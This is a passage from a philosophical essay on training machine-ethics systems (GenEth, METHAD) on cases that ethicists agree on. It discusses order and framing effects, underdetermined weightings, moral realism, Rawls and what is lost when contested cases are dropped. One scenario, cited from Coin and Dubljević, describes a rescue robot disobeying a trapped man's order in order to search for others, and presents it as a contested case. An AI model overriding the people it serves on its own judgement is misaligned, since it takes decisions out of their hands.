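Order effects as strong as the trolley one also seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers picked nine other pairs of related questions where they thought order might matter, such as the footbridge case and normative theory, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests. They then tested every pair in the survey, making 9,900 comparisons. Apart from the trolley pair, only one pair showed an effect that stood out. Its two questions have no obvious connection, and the effect may be due to chance.

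### Do experts have any advantage?

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases have often dismissed experiments on the public, arguing that trained philosophers would do better. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested this "expertise defence" in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, using five kinds of framing specified in advance. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople the same five scenarios, worded to make people either more or less likely to agree with a moral claim.

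In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl, standing on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople's ratings but not on philosophers'. This is the study's best evidence that philosophers have an advantage, but Wiegmann conceded, in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, that the result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. He would still bet on a successful replication.

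With the five scenarios combined, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the strict standard, the wording significantly affected philosophers only in a version of the disease problem. By a looser standard, it affected philosophers in three of the five scenarios and laypeople in four.

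The fifth scenario tested whether philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching someone else do it, as Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, and they mention another failed replication. So at least one of the biases researchers have attributed to philosophers is probably not real.

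Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers do better on some effects and not on others, and that nobody can tell which without running the experiment. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* likewise proposes asking when philosophers' expertise works instead of whether they are experts. That question is useful to a builder, who does not need ethicists to be reliable about everything.

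### One case, two labels

When ethicists' judgement of a case depends on the order in which they see the cases, the same case can look agreed or contested. Among the PhilPapers respondents who took a side, five people picked at random would be unanimous about the switch case 56% of the time if they saw it first, and 28% of the time if they saw the footbridge case first. A builder who keeps only unanimous cases would therefore be half as likely to keep the switch case if the footbridge case came first.

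The wording of the disease problem can change its label. A majority of a five-person panel would choose the gamble about 93% of the time when the description is about deaths, but the safe programme about 81% of the time when it is about lives saved. If GenEth received both versions with the same scores, the program would detect a contradiction. The ethicist ought to change one of her verdicts, but if she felt sure of both, she might well invent a feature to distinguish the versions.

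Order effects are hard to avoid in GenEth because an ethicist enters the cases one at a time. If she has just decided that a car should take control from a driver drifting out of the lane, she may judge the next driver more harshly. A builder could check for this by giving the cases to different ethicists in different orders and wordings, but that takes more ethicists than most projects have.

The level of agreement about a case would not show how easily verdicts on it shift. Philosophers agree more about the switch case than about the footbridge, yet in the 2015 experiment the order of the cases shifted the average rating for switching by 1.0 and the rating for pushing by only 0.3. Pushing also got a more extreme average rating, 5.3 compared with 3.7 for switching. Perhaps people's verdicts are steadier when they feel strongly, though two cases are not enough to establish that.

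If wording affects ethicists' verdicts less when they feel strongly about a case, their verdict on a lucid woman who refuses a blood transfusion would probably hold however the case is described, since most would find it abhorrent to force one on her. If the woman is feverish and only half understands the doctor, an ethicist may have no strong feeling either way. The ethicist might then give one answer if the description says that the woman "refuses a transfusion" and another if it says that she "will die without one".

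## What a principle learned from agreement represents

Suppose a builder has solved the problems of panels and wording, so that all the ethicists firmly agree on every case in the training set. A program can then find a principle that reproduces every label, but it may not have learned how the ethicists weigh one duty against another, because the agreed cases may not contain that information.

### What agreed cases leave open

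Two hypothetical ethicists, P and Q, advise the builder of a care robot that reminds residents to take their medicine. Both judge an action by adding up its differentials for autonomy and benefit, but P doubles the autonomy differential and Q doubles the benefit differential. The table lists the differentials for three decisions, measured in favour of the action described.

| Action | Autonomy | Benefit | P's total | Q's total |
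|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a resident decline a mild sleeping aid | +3 | −1 | +5 | +1 |
| Wake a dozing resident for her antibiotic | −1 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| Let a resident finish a phone call before her vitamin tablet | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

P and Q would both let the resident decline the sleeping aid, and both would wake the other resident for her antibiotic. They disagree about the phone call, which Q would interrupt and P would not. A builder who selects cases for agreement keeps the first two and drops the phone call.

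Let r be the weight of autonomy divided by the weight of benefit, so that r is 2 for P and 1/2 for Q. A program gets the sleeping aid right if 3r − 1 > 0, which means r > 1/3. It gets the antibiotic right if 3 − r > 0, which means r < 3. Any ratio between 1/3 and 3 therefore reproduces both labels. The answer for the phone call depends on whether r is above or below 1, which the remaining cases don't determine.

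Adding more agreed cases hardly helps. GenEth's widest scales allow differentials from −4 to 4, so there are 16 ways for an action to gain on autonomy and lose on benefit. P and Q give opposite verdicts on eight of them, and in four more one of the two is indifferent. They agree on only the four that have three or four points on one side and one point on the other. A program trained on all four could only narrow r to between 1/3 and 3. On a finer scale, closer cases would narrow the range towards 1/2 to 2, but no agreed case could exclude either P's ratio or Q's.

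The same is true of any panel and any way of judging, including one that follows no formula. Write fᵢ(c) for the verdict of panel member i on case c. The builder keeps the case only if

f₁(c) = f₂(c) = … = fₙ(c),

and the shared verdict becomes the label. On every case the builder keeps, then, fᵢ(c) is the same as the label, whichever member i is. Each member's own way of judging fits the whole training set perfectly. It would also fit a million more cases chosen in the same way, so those cases could not give a program any reason to prefer one member's judgement to another's.

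P and Q are invented, and the proof is an elementary deduction. It assumes that the builder requires unanimity, since a majority vote can produce labels that some members reject. It also assumes that each ethicist judges consistently, though the experiments on order and wording give some reason to doubt this.

Agreed cases teach a program roughly the outer limits of the panel's opinion. The antibiotic case rules out the view that autonomy always comes first, and the sleeping aid case rules out the view that only benefit counts. These limits are as far apart as the ethicists' own views. If P and Q weighed the duties identically, they would agree on every case, the builder would not drop any, and the cases could fix the ratio as closely as the scale allowed.

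### What the program puts in the gap

The robot still has to do something when a resident is on the phone. If the training cases do not determine what it should do, the answer depends on preferences that the designers built into the learning program, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias. A program that favours the middle of the range would weigh the two duties equally. It would agree with Q when a gain of 2 on autonomy means a loss of 3 on benefit, and with P when a gain of 3 on autonomy means a loss of 2 on benefit, although neither ethicist weighs the duties equally. A program that starts from random weights, as METHAD's training did, could settle anywhere in the range, and training it again could give a different result.

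GenEth selects the most permissive rule that fits the cases. Working through its steps by hand with the sleeping aid and the antibiotic gives a one-part principle, under which an action is preferable to another if it is at most 2 points worse on each of autonomy and benefit. Letting the resident finish her call and interrupting her both pass this test, so each action counts as preferable to the other, which in practice is a tie.

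The published driving principle has ties of the same kind. Anderson and Anderson do not report them, but they can be checked by applying the principle's five parts by hand. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and clip a plastic crate, or move slightly over the line and miss it. Staying is better by 1 on lane-keeping, moving over is better by 1 on preventing collisions, and the two are equal on everything else. Each action is preferable to the other, as with the driver who swerves to avoid a child, because either gain is enough by itself to make an action preferable.

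That might be a close call, but the principle also produces ties when no considerations conflict. Suppose the car can miss the crate without leaving its lane. Under the principle, missing the crate is preferable to hitting it, because it does better on preventing collisions. But hitting it also counts as preferable to missing it, because the last part of the principle requires only that an action be no more than 1 worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm to people. It sets no limit on how much worse the action can be on preventing collisions.

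These ties can also make it impossible to rank actions consistently. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as sorting actions into ranked groups, with equal preference inside each group. Suppose a car can brake in time, clip a bollard, or miss the bollard but endanger a pedestrian. Clipping the bollard scores 1 lower than braking on preventing collisions, and endangering the pedestrian scores 2 lower than braking on preventing harm. Under the principle, clipping the bollard ties with both other actions, but braking is better than endangering the pedestrian. No set of ranked groups can represent these results, because the two ties would put all three actions in the same group.

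The medication principle behaves similarly. If notifying a supervisor would do 1 better on minimising harm and 1 worse on autonomy than not notifying, the principle makes each action preferable to the other, so they tie. Such ties matter when a robot uses the principle to choose what to do. Anderson and Anderson imagine a care robot, ETHEL, that re-ranks its possible actions whenever circumstances change and takes the highest-ranked one. They write that if several actions tie for first place, the system can choose any of them.

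GenEth starts with every action tied, and each new case breaks only as many ties as it has to. A tie can therefore mean that the ethicists think two actions equally good, that nobody has entered a case that separates them, or that the builder dropped the relevant case because the ethicists disagreed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), the Andersons recommend keeping people in the loop when "the ethics is not agreed upon", but a robot could not identify those situations from the learned principle alone.

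More agreed cases would fix the driving principle. Every ethicist would surely say that a car should avoid hitting a crate if doing so has no downside, and adding that case would remove the tie. The phone call is different because P and Q have considered it and disagree, so a builder who keeps only agreed cases can never add a case that settles it.

### The moral truth

On the most ambitious reading, the learned principle states how much the duties really weigh. This requires that the labels be correct and that the principle extend them correctly to new cases. Correct labels don't guarantee a correct extension. If the true ratio were P's 2, both labels that P and Q agree on would be correct, but a program could still learn Q's 1/2 from them.

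There must also be a moral truth for the principle to state, and moral anti-realists deny that there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains that theorists dispute whether people who disagree morally have conflicting beliefs or conflicting attitudes. If moral verdicts express attitudes, ethicists who agree share an attitude, and it is much less clear what would make them correct.

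Assuming that there are moral facts, the case for trusting the labels needs three premises:

1. Competence: each ethicist is more likely to be right than wrong about the case.
2. Independence: the ethicists reach their verdicts separately, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.
3. Explanation: the best explanation of their agreement is that they have all recognised the truth.

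If the premises hold, agreement is powerful evidence. Suppose each of n ethicists is right with probability p, and the two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The probability that a unanimous panel is right is then

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

Five ethicists who are each right 60% of the time will be right 88% of the time when they all agree. At 70% each, the figure is 99%. But if each is right half the time, their agreement is no evidence that they are right, and if each is right 40% of the time, they will be wrong 88% of the time when they all agree.

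#### Competence

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that even if moral experts exist, we can't identify them. A weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, but she held that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right, as Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. She added that long study has not led philosophers to converge.

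McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, writes that people credit someone with an unusually good sense of right and wrong when her judgements on specific issues largely match their own, and rarely do so when she often contradicts them. A builder who recruits ethicists for their good judgement will probably do the same and end up with a panel whose members agree partly because they all agree with the builder.

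One way round this is to define competence without looking at anyone's verdicts. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls described a competent moral judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, allows for her own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were hers. He deliberately left her moral opinions out of the definition, because it would be circular to pick judges who accept certain principles and then defend those principles on the grounds that such judges accept them.

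A builder could sensibly screen ethicists by Rawls's criteria, but would still not know how often the ethicists who passed were right. Rawls called the qualities he listed the conditions under which moral insight, "assuming it exists", is most likely to assert itself. Two careful, informed and sympathetic people can still disagree about abortion, and when they do, at least one of them is wrong.

Sherman replies to McGrath that people can sometimes tell who is less reliable without knowing who is right. He uses an example from the philosopher Nathan King, which McGrath accepted. Abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement. Money distorts people's judgement on other subjects, so it probably does so in ethics too. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, goes further, arguing that the key premise of McGrath's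 argument is inadequately supported and probably false. A builder can therefore exclude ethicists who have a stake in the answer or whose verdicts depend on false beliefs. That improves a panel, but it does not show that the remaining ethicists are right more than half the time.

These sceptical arguments concern contested questions. In *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement* (2015), Cross argues that when moral philosophers with roughly equal credentials disagree about a practical issue, other people have no good reason to defer to them. The argument does not challenge agreed cases, and it supports the Andersons' decision to avoid contested ones. McGrath's position, as Sherman describes it, allows people to be fairly confident that a view of theirs is justified if everyone, or nearly everyone, shares it.

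It is much easier to believe that ethicists are competent when the question is easy. In *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, Hilary Kornblith points out that people know rape is immoral without any sophisticated reflection, and that moral knowledge is not limited to moral philosophers, or even to adults. So an ethicist is very likely right that a robot should call a nurse for a resident in distress, but nearly anyone else would be right too, and the builder hardly needed an ethicist for this case.

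This would be different if ethicists were reliable because they knew a theory that other people did not. *Why moral expertise needs moral theory* argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. On that account, most moral philosophers would probably not qualify as experts, since no theory has majority support among philosophers. Yet they agree about many cases despite holding different theories, so their reliability about those cases probably comes from something they share with everyone else.

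#### Independence

McGrath argues that people naturally tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them, and that a person can gain real moral knowledge this way even if she cannot state the reasons that make the belief true. This is a plausible account of how most people know that cruelty is wrong, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that a belief is true. If five ethicists took a belief from the same teachers, their agreement is little better evidence than the teachers' opinion.

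Suppose again that each of five ethicists is right 60% of the time. On half of all cases they judge separately, and on the other half they all repeat a view learned from a common source, which is also right 60% of the time. Most unanimous verdicts then come from the common source, and the probability that a unanimous panel is right falls from 88% to 62%, barely above the 60% for a single ethicist.

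*Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022) considers an analogy that makes the dependence look less damaging. People mostly learn from others that the earth is round, and they would have believed it flat if their society had taught that. Few people conclude from this that they do not know its shape. But astronomers and sailors have checked the earth's shape, and McGrath complained that nobody can check a moral verdict in a similar way.

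Builders can make a panel more independent by choosing people who learned their ethics in different places. Based on the surveys of bioethicists, they could mix theists with atheists, and based on the PhilPapers results, consequentialists with deontologists. When such people agree, a common upbringing is less likely to be the reason, but they will agree on fewer cases.

#### Explanation

Keeping only the cases that a panel agrees on produces some of the agreement. Five people answering by coin toss would be unanimous on one case in 16 on average, so a builder with 300 candidate cases would keep about 19. Builders should therefore report how many cases the panel rejected. Chance does not explain the results of the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, though, because it would have produced about two unanimous dilemmas instead of 17.

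Ethicists may agree on a judgment because it is true, but they may also agree because they share an upbringing, a profession or an interest. David Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's *Moral Knowledge*, quotes her observation that the claim that slavery is unjust now seems obvious to many people but would once have seemed obviously false to countless others who understood it thoroughly. A panel of respectable men in a slave-owning society might have unanimously reached the wrong answer about slavery.

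Their unanimity would also have depended on who was asked. Sherman notes that the surviving opinions on slavery are mostly those of the powerful, who were also most likely to benefit from it. Those who accepted slavery may have been a minority for much of history. If enslaved people had been on the panel, slavery would have been a contested case. A builder who sees only agreement cannot tell whether everyone recognises the same truth or the people who would object are missing.

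Moral truth can explain ethicists' agreement only if they have some way of detecting it. *Ethics how hard can it be* (2025) considers whether moral truth is easier to reach than other truth. If it is, a realist has to explain why, while still holding that people's moral beliefs can differ from the moral facts. Ross's comparison with seeing that two and two make four would be one attempt to explain this.

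The premises are most believable together when people with different religions, theories and interests agree, and would have lost nothing by disagreeing. Their agreement that doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment comes close to meeting this standard, so a builder can reasonably treat the label as correct. Treating a label as correct is far riskier when the verdict rests on one ethicist's idea of what her colleagues would say. Even a good label is evidence only for the verdict on that case. To learn the relative weight of two duties, a builder needs verdicts on cases where the duties are more evenly balanced, and diverse panels are less likely to agree on those.

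#### Acting on someone else's verdict

Even a correct principle would not give its users everything they want from ethics. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath asked why deferring to experts seems stranger about morality than about other subjects. It seems fine to believe that Tartu is in Estonia because a geographer said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is permissible only because an ethicist said so. If there were deep moral facts that some people were better placed to discover, the two beliefs should seem equally sensible.

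*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because it is suspicious to defer to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer. This explanation does not require denying that there are moral facts. If it is right, a nurse has little reason to accept a robot's moral verdict unless she thinks the ethicists who trained it were better placed than she is.

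McGrath adds that people who accept a moral view because they trust someone else typically do not understand why it is true, so they cannot give the reasons others expect. GenEth can point the nurse to a training case, but the case's label does not include the ethicists' reasons for their verdict.

### A summary of the panel

A builder can avoid all these difficulties by claiming only that the learned principle summarises what a particular group of ethicists thinks, as an opinion poll summarises what voters think, and not that the ethicists are right.

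A learned principle represents the ethicists' agreed judgments on the training cases, at least in GenEth, which has to reproduce every label. For new cases, the principle is only a prediction of their judgments. A program that weighs autonomy and benefit equally will always agree with at least one of P and Q, but over a whole day's decisions it will behave like neither, because it follows an average of their views that neither of them holds.

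The program can also contradict the whole panel. On a coarse scale, the agreed cases allow weighting autonomy 2.8 times as heavily as benefit, so a loss of 2 on autonomy outweighs a gain of 5 on benefit, though P and Q would both take the gain. The driving principle makes a similar error when it treats hitting a crate as no worse than missing it, since nobody holds that view.

If the principle is a summary of the ethicists' opinions, it should be tested by giving the same ethicists new cases and counting how often it predicts their answers. The Ethical Turing Test did this with the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all 11 new questions. The outside ethicists' answers tested whether a summary of one group's opinions also fits other people's. Neither result shows whether anyone's answers were correct, but that isn't needed to test a summary of opinions.

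A principle that only summarises ethicists' opinions has no authority of its own. A resident who asks why the robot reported her to a supervisor would learn that some ethicists, none of whom has met her, would have approved. That might satisfy her if she had a reason to care what they think, such as their training or the fairness of the process that chose them. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley suggest that moral philosophers could be specialist members of a wider expert community of moral decision-makers. If so, a principle learned from a panel of philosophers alone would summarise only part of the relevant opinion, and nurses or patients might reasonably ask why theirs was left out.

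### Settled law and professional norms

The rules ethicists live under influence their opinions, so the learned principle may instead represent the settled law and professional norms of a place and time. Some evidence supports this. Bioethicists agree most strongly about a competent adult's right to refuse treatment, which the law in many countries also protects. Two of the five duties in the driving principle, staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit, are traffic rules.

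The fit is far from perfect, even in these examples. In the hospital case, the ethicists let another duty outweigh the speed limit. Some of the verdicts they agree on also concern matters the law doesn't cover, such as Ross's appointment with a friend.

When ethicists' agreement matches the law, it can be hard to tell which came first. Ethicists may approve of respecting refusals because their hospitals have required it for as long as they have worked there. Legislators and professional bodies may also have adopted the rule because people already found the reasons for it convincing. The research commission's Belmont Report shows that ethical agreement can also lead to official guidance.

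A principle that represents moral truth should hold everywhere, but one that represents local norms could give bad advice elsewhere or go out of date when the law changes. METHAD's builders recognised this danger when they left out justice. A builder could test for it by collecting cases that ethicists agree on but that the law doesn't cover or decides differently. If the principle fits those cases as well as the rest, it probably represents more than the rules. If it doesn't, the builder might do better to start from the rules themselves, which people can read and have some power to change.

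However, rules often don't specify how to weigh one duty against another. A hospital's policy may require staff to respect a patient's wishes and to protect her from harm, without stating how much harm justifies overriding which wishes. Cases that ethicists agree on could help fill in the policy, at least where the answer is clear. The learned principle would then interpret the norms, as a judge's decisions interpret a statute.

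### A step towards reflective equilibrium

Rawls's 1951 paper is the closest thing to a philosophical defence of learning principles from agreed cases, although it was not about machines. After describing competent judges, Rawls limited which of their judgements count. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer by her decision. She must have looked carefully into the facts and feel certain of the answer. The case should preferably not be especially difficult. The judgement must also be stable, meaning that competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at different times and places.

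The last of these conditions is that the judges agree. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, Rawls counts none of their judgements, because it seems unreasonable to him to have any confidence in a judgement that competent people disagree about.

After collecting these "considered judgments", Rawls wanted to find a set of principles that anyone could apply to the same cases with the same results. He called such a set an explication. GenEth's consistent principle is much the same thing, produced by a program. For Rawls, however, an explication was a heuristic for finding reasonable principles. He presumed that, if reasonable principles exist, an explication of all the considered judgments would at least approximate them. He also wrote that an explication fails if it gives no verdict or the wrong verdict on some considered judgment. The driving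 principle fails in this way when it ranks hitting the crate equal to missing it.

GenEth departs from Rawls's procedure in several ways. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, but all of GenEth's driving cases are hypothetical. He required no special training of the people judging, whereas the Andersons want experts in ethics. He also excluded judgements that people reach by consciously applying an ethical principle, because judgements derived from a principle cannot fairly test it. Ethicists may find this condition harder to meet than most people do. If a consequentialist works out her verdicts from her theory, a program that learns from them will recover the theory.

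Rawls later called the larger process reflective equilibrium. A person compares her principles with her judgements about cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. GenEth carries out part of this process when it prompts the ethicist to resolve a contradiction. The resulting principle is a working hypothesis that may change when the ethicist enters another case, which is consistent with the Andersons' description of its rulings as provisional.

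McGrath doubts that the process can do as much as philosophers have hoped. It is not necessary for moral knowledge, since people who have never attempted it know that slavery is wrong. It is also not sufficient, because careful reasoning from bad starting points leads to bad conclusions. In an example that Phillips quotes, someone's considered judgements include the view that morality occasionally requires us to kill at random. She could make all her other beliefs consistent with this view and still not be justified in holding them. McGrath thinks a better version of the method would start from judgements that people already know or justifiably believe to be true.

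Phillips accepts that individuals can have moral knowledge without the method, but he defends it as a standard for a society's moral thinking. He argues that a community can do no better than to start from its considered judgements and reason well from them. If some of those judgements turn out to be wrong, the community was unlucky, but it can still claim to have been justified. This defence helps a builder whose ethicists discuss one another's reasons and revise their verdicts. It helps less if the builder collects separate verdicts and keeps those that match, because the ethicists then do not deliberate together.

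Agreement also does not show that the deliberation is finished. P and Q have each reached an equilibrium on the sleeping aid and the antibiotic, and they could reflect on those two cases for years without finding anything to revise. They would discover that they weigh autonomy and benefit differently only if somebody asked them about the phone call.

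## What is lost when contested cases are left out

How much a builder loses by leaving out a contested case depends on why the ethicists disagreed about it, and she usually doesn't know the reason.

### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose the woman with the bleeding ulcer is feverish and only half understands the doctor, and ten ethicists read her case. Six would accept her refusal of blood and four would treat her.

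Some dissenting ethicists may have made a mistake, such as misreading the description. Leaving a case out loses the least information when the disagreement is noise of this kind, but it still loses some. Suppose five ethicists judge separately and each is right 80% of the time. They will be unanimous on about a third of cases and almost never wrong on those, while the majority will be right on 94% of all cases. From 300 candidate cases, a builder who insists on unanimity gets about 98, while one who takes the majority verdict gets all 300, with about 17 labeled wrongly. GenEth may do better with the 98, since a single wrong label can distort its bounds. METHAD doesn't have to match every label, so it could probably tolerate 17 mistakes in exchange for three times as many cases.

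The ethicists may also have assumed different facts. Perhaps six pictured a tired woman who follows most of what the doctor says, and four pictured one who doesn't know where she is. The Norwegian ethics committees likewise made different assumptions about whether their patient was suffering. The remedy is to ask each ethicist what she assumed and then write a separate case for each set of facts. If the ethicists agree on both, the contested case has produced two agreed ones that would have been lost if it had been left out. Because the two cases differ in only one respect, they help to show where the ethicists' verdict changes.

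Or one ethicist may have noticed something the others missed, for instance that the woman's brother, who belongs to the same church, has been answering for her. In that case the disagreement is a chance to discover a duty. GenEth added "interaction" to its list because two of an ethicist's verdicts conflicted, and a conflict between two ethicists could lead to a similar addition if the builder asked both for their reasons.

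If all ten agree about the facts and the features, they may still weigh them differently, and then the split itself is information. Suppose each ethicist has a threshold, and overrides a patient's wishes when the benefit gained for each point of autonomy lost is above it. The share of ethicists who would override at a given ratio x is then

F(x) = the share of ethicists whose threshold is below x.

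The table gives invented answers from ten ethicists to five cases.

| Benefit gained for each point of autonomy lost | Ethicists who would override |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 3 of 10 |
| 1.5 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 |

Keeping only the cases the ethicists agree on leaves the top and bottom rows, which show that everyone's threshold lies between 0.5 and 3. The three contested rows show that the panel's median threshold lies between 1 and 1.5, and that two ethicists have thresholds above 2. A builder who wanted the relative weight to reflect the panel's median opinion would need the contested rows.

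### When no single answer is right

All ten ethicists may think that the doctor could permissibly take either of two actions. If the form makes them choose, six might choose one action and four the other, and the builder will record a disagreement even though they all agree. A third label, which GenEth lacks, would capture their shared verdict. That verdict is worth learning because it means that a machine should leave the choice to the people concerned.

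The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Part of her argument applies to the care home resident who is on the phone when her vitamin tablet is due. Suppose letting her finish the call seems neither better nor worse than interrupting her. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better option. Letting her finish and then asking when she would like the tablet is slightly better than just letting her finish. But someone could agree with this and still not think that letting her finish and then asking is better than interrupting her. If so, the original options were not equal.

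This shows only that the options are not equal, and they might still be impossible to compare. Chang replies that Mozart is clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. If the sculptor improves little by little until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single small step seems able to make the two artists incomparable. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even if neither is more creative and they are not equal. Others, notably John Broome, think it is merely vague which of two such options is better.

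If Chang is right, a program that gives each action a total score cannot represent what the ethicists think. When two totals are equal, raising one always makes it the larger. GenEth's sets of bounds are more flexible. Take a principle on which an action is preferable if

- it does at least 1 better on autonomy and no more than 1 worse on benefit, or
- it does at least 1 better on benefit and no more than 2 worse on autonomy.

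When the two actions differ by one point on each duty, letting the resident finish ties with interrupting her. If asking about the tablet adds another point of autonomy, the tie remains, though asking is still preferable to not asking. This is the pattern Chang describes. But GenEth would reach such a principle only by luck, because no label marks two actions as on a par.

Asking for reasons can help show which of these explanations applies, which a count of verdicts cannot do. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried this with annotators who labelled whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators explained each label and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. The researchers treated a label as a genuine difference in reading if the annotator still accepted at least one of her reasons for it, and as an error if she accepted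 none. A panel of ethicists could do the same with a few hundred cases.

### Whole considerations disappear

METHAD has no input for justice because its builders found no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources. Meier and colleagues add that distributive justice has little relevance in most discussions of individual patients, which may be true on a ward with enough beds.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Automating Justice* that any such algorithm is unethical if it omits justice. They say that social, economic and political facts are bound up with the other considerations in an ethical judgement, and they point to the barriers that kept some people from critical care and vaccines during the pandemic. A patient who came to hospital late because she could not afford to come earlier may have a worse prognosis, which METHAD would treat as a purely medical fact.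 Their complaint also covers procedural justice, the fairness of how people reach decisions, but it is less persuasive there because METHAD's builders discuss procedure at some length and chose a kind of program whose workings people can inspect and change.

Leaving out justice could also distort the duties that remain. Meier and colleagues warn of omitted-variable bias, in which a program attributes an outcome to the factors it records when the real cause is a factor it doesn't record. They imagine a version of METHAD that doesn't ask whether a treatment reduces quality of life. It would learn to recommend treatment whenever the gain in life expectancy was large enough, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain.

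The same could happen with justice. Suppose a committee advises against another week of intensive care partly because someone else needs the bed. METHAD could learn to match that advice only by giving more weight to something it does record, such as the treatment's side effects. It might then advise against the same treatment in a hospital with empty beds. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suspect the opposite distortion, a bias towards treatment. They think METHAD gives too much weight to outcomes and that removing fairness may have contributed to the bias.

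METHAD's builders dropped justice entirely, but they could have kept the cases about it that ethicists agree on. Egalitarians, utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians have no agreed theory of justice, yet they would presumably all object if a patient got the last intensive-care bed by bribing a nurse. Training on cases like this would have given the program some notion of fairness, though it would not have shown whether a bed should go to the younger of two patients.

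### The cases people ask about

Doctors seldom call an ethics consultant about a case everybody agrees on. *Ethical Algorithmic Advice* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) describes METHAD as a system for clinicians who face difficult ethical questions. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023), written by two of METHAD's builders, suggests the more modest use of giving patients and relatives informal guidance in cases not important or controversial enough for an ethics committee. A program trained on clear cases is much better suited to the modest use. The trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* describes a clinical ethics algorithm that "could only solve fairly simple cases".

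Test scores can hide how poorly a program handles contested cases. These cases have no agreed label to score an answer against, so a builder who drops them from training will usually drop them from the test as well. Suppose a program gives sound advice on 95% of agreed cases, but informed ethicists would find only half of its advice on contested cases defensible. The program will still score 95% on the test. If nine in ten decisions on a hospital ward are agreed cases, about 91% of the program's advice will be sound. But if four in five of the cases people ask about are contested, the figure falls to 59%.

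The approach that Coin and Dubljević favour shows how little clear cases can teach about trade-offs. They judge a situation by the agent, the deed and the consequences, and score each from −2 to +2. They would let machines decide first only where all three are good or all three are bad. In those situations the three components don't conflict, so there is nothing to weigh. If each component is either good or bad, six of the eight possible combinations involve a conflict.

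One of Coin and Dubljević's scenarios contains such a conflict. A rescue robot in a collapsed building finds a man whose leg is trapped and another person who is unconscious. It amputates the man's leg with his consent. He then orders it to take both of them out, in case the rest of the building falls. The robot searches for other survivors instead and finds two, and all four people recover. It disobeyed the man and risked two lives it knew about for others that might not have been there, and the good outcome doesn't settle whether it should have. Coin and Dubljević want researchers to put scenarios like this to many different groups of people.

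### Minority reasons

In the survey by Räsänen and his colleagues, 26.5% of bioethics scholars agreed that disability is a mere difference and not a medical condition. Suppose those who hold this view give one verdict on a case and everyone else gives the other. A panel of five scholars picked at random would split 78% of the time, and anyone building a training set only from unanimous verdicts would then drop the case. The panel would agree on the majority's verdict 21% of the time, and on the minority's about once in 800 panels. The training set would therefore include the minority's verdicts almost only in cases where their view makes no difference to the verdict.

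A minority view may still be supported by evidence. Meier and colleagues note that people without disabilities often underestimate the quality of life of people with them. If clinicians make that mistake when they enter a patient's details, METHAD will underestimate how much treatment could help. The title of a commentary by Maya Sabatello, listed on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, refers to AI tools for moral decisions "in the absence of disability ethics". Ethicists who share her concern might catch the mistake, but a builder would drop their verdicts for lack of agreement.

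Majority voting is little better at preserving minority reasons. People who hold the view about disability would be a majority on a five-person panel only 12% of the time. To preserve their reasons, a builder would have to record dissenting verdicts and the explanations for them.

### Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard was a British baby with a rare inherited disease that left him unable to breathe without a machine. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment. His doctors thought it would only prolong his suffering. In 2017 the courts sided with the doctors, and he died that July.

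In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) use his case to question what METHAD could learn from its training data.

1. To help committees make the right decision, a program has to shed light on difficult cases.
2. METHAD's training cases involve rather obvious decisions.
3. What a program learns from obvious cases helps with difficult ones only if the same trade-offs apply to both.
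4. In ethics it is often unclear whether they do, and that is part of what makes a case difficult.
5. So it is unclear whether the program would judge difficult cases more accurately than people do.

Their example of an obvious case is an unconscious adult who needs a difficult emergency operation. The operation is likely to save his life, and that benefit clearly outweighs some short-term pain. Charlie's case involved three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life.

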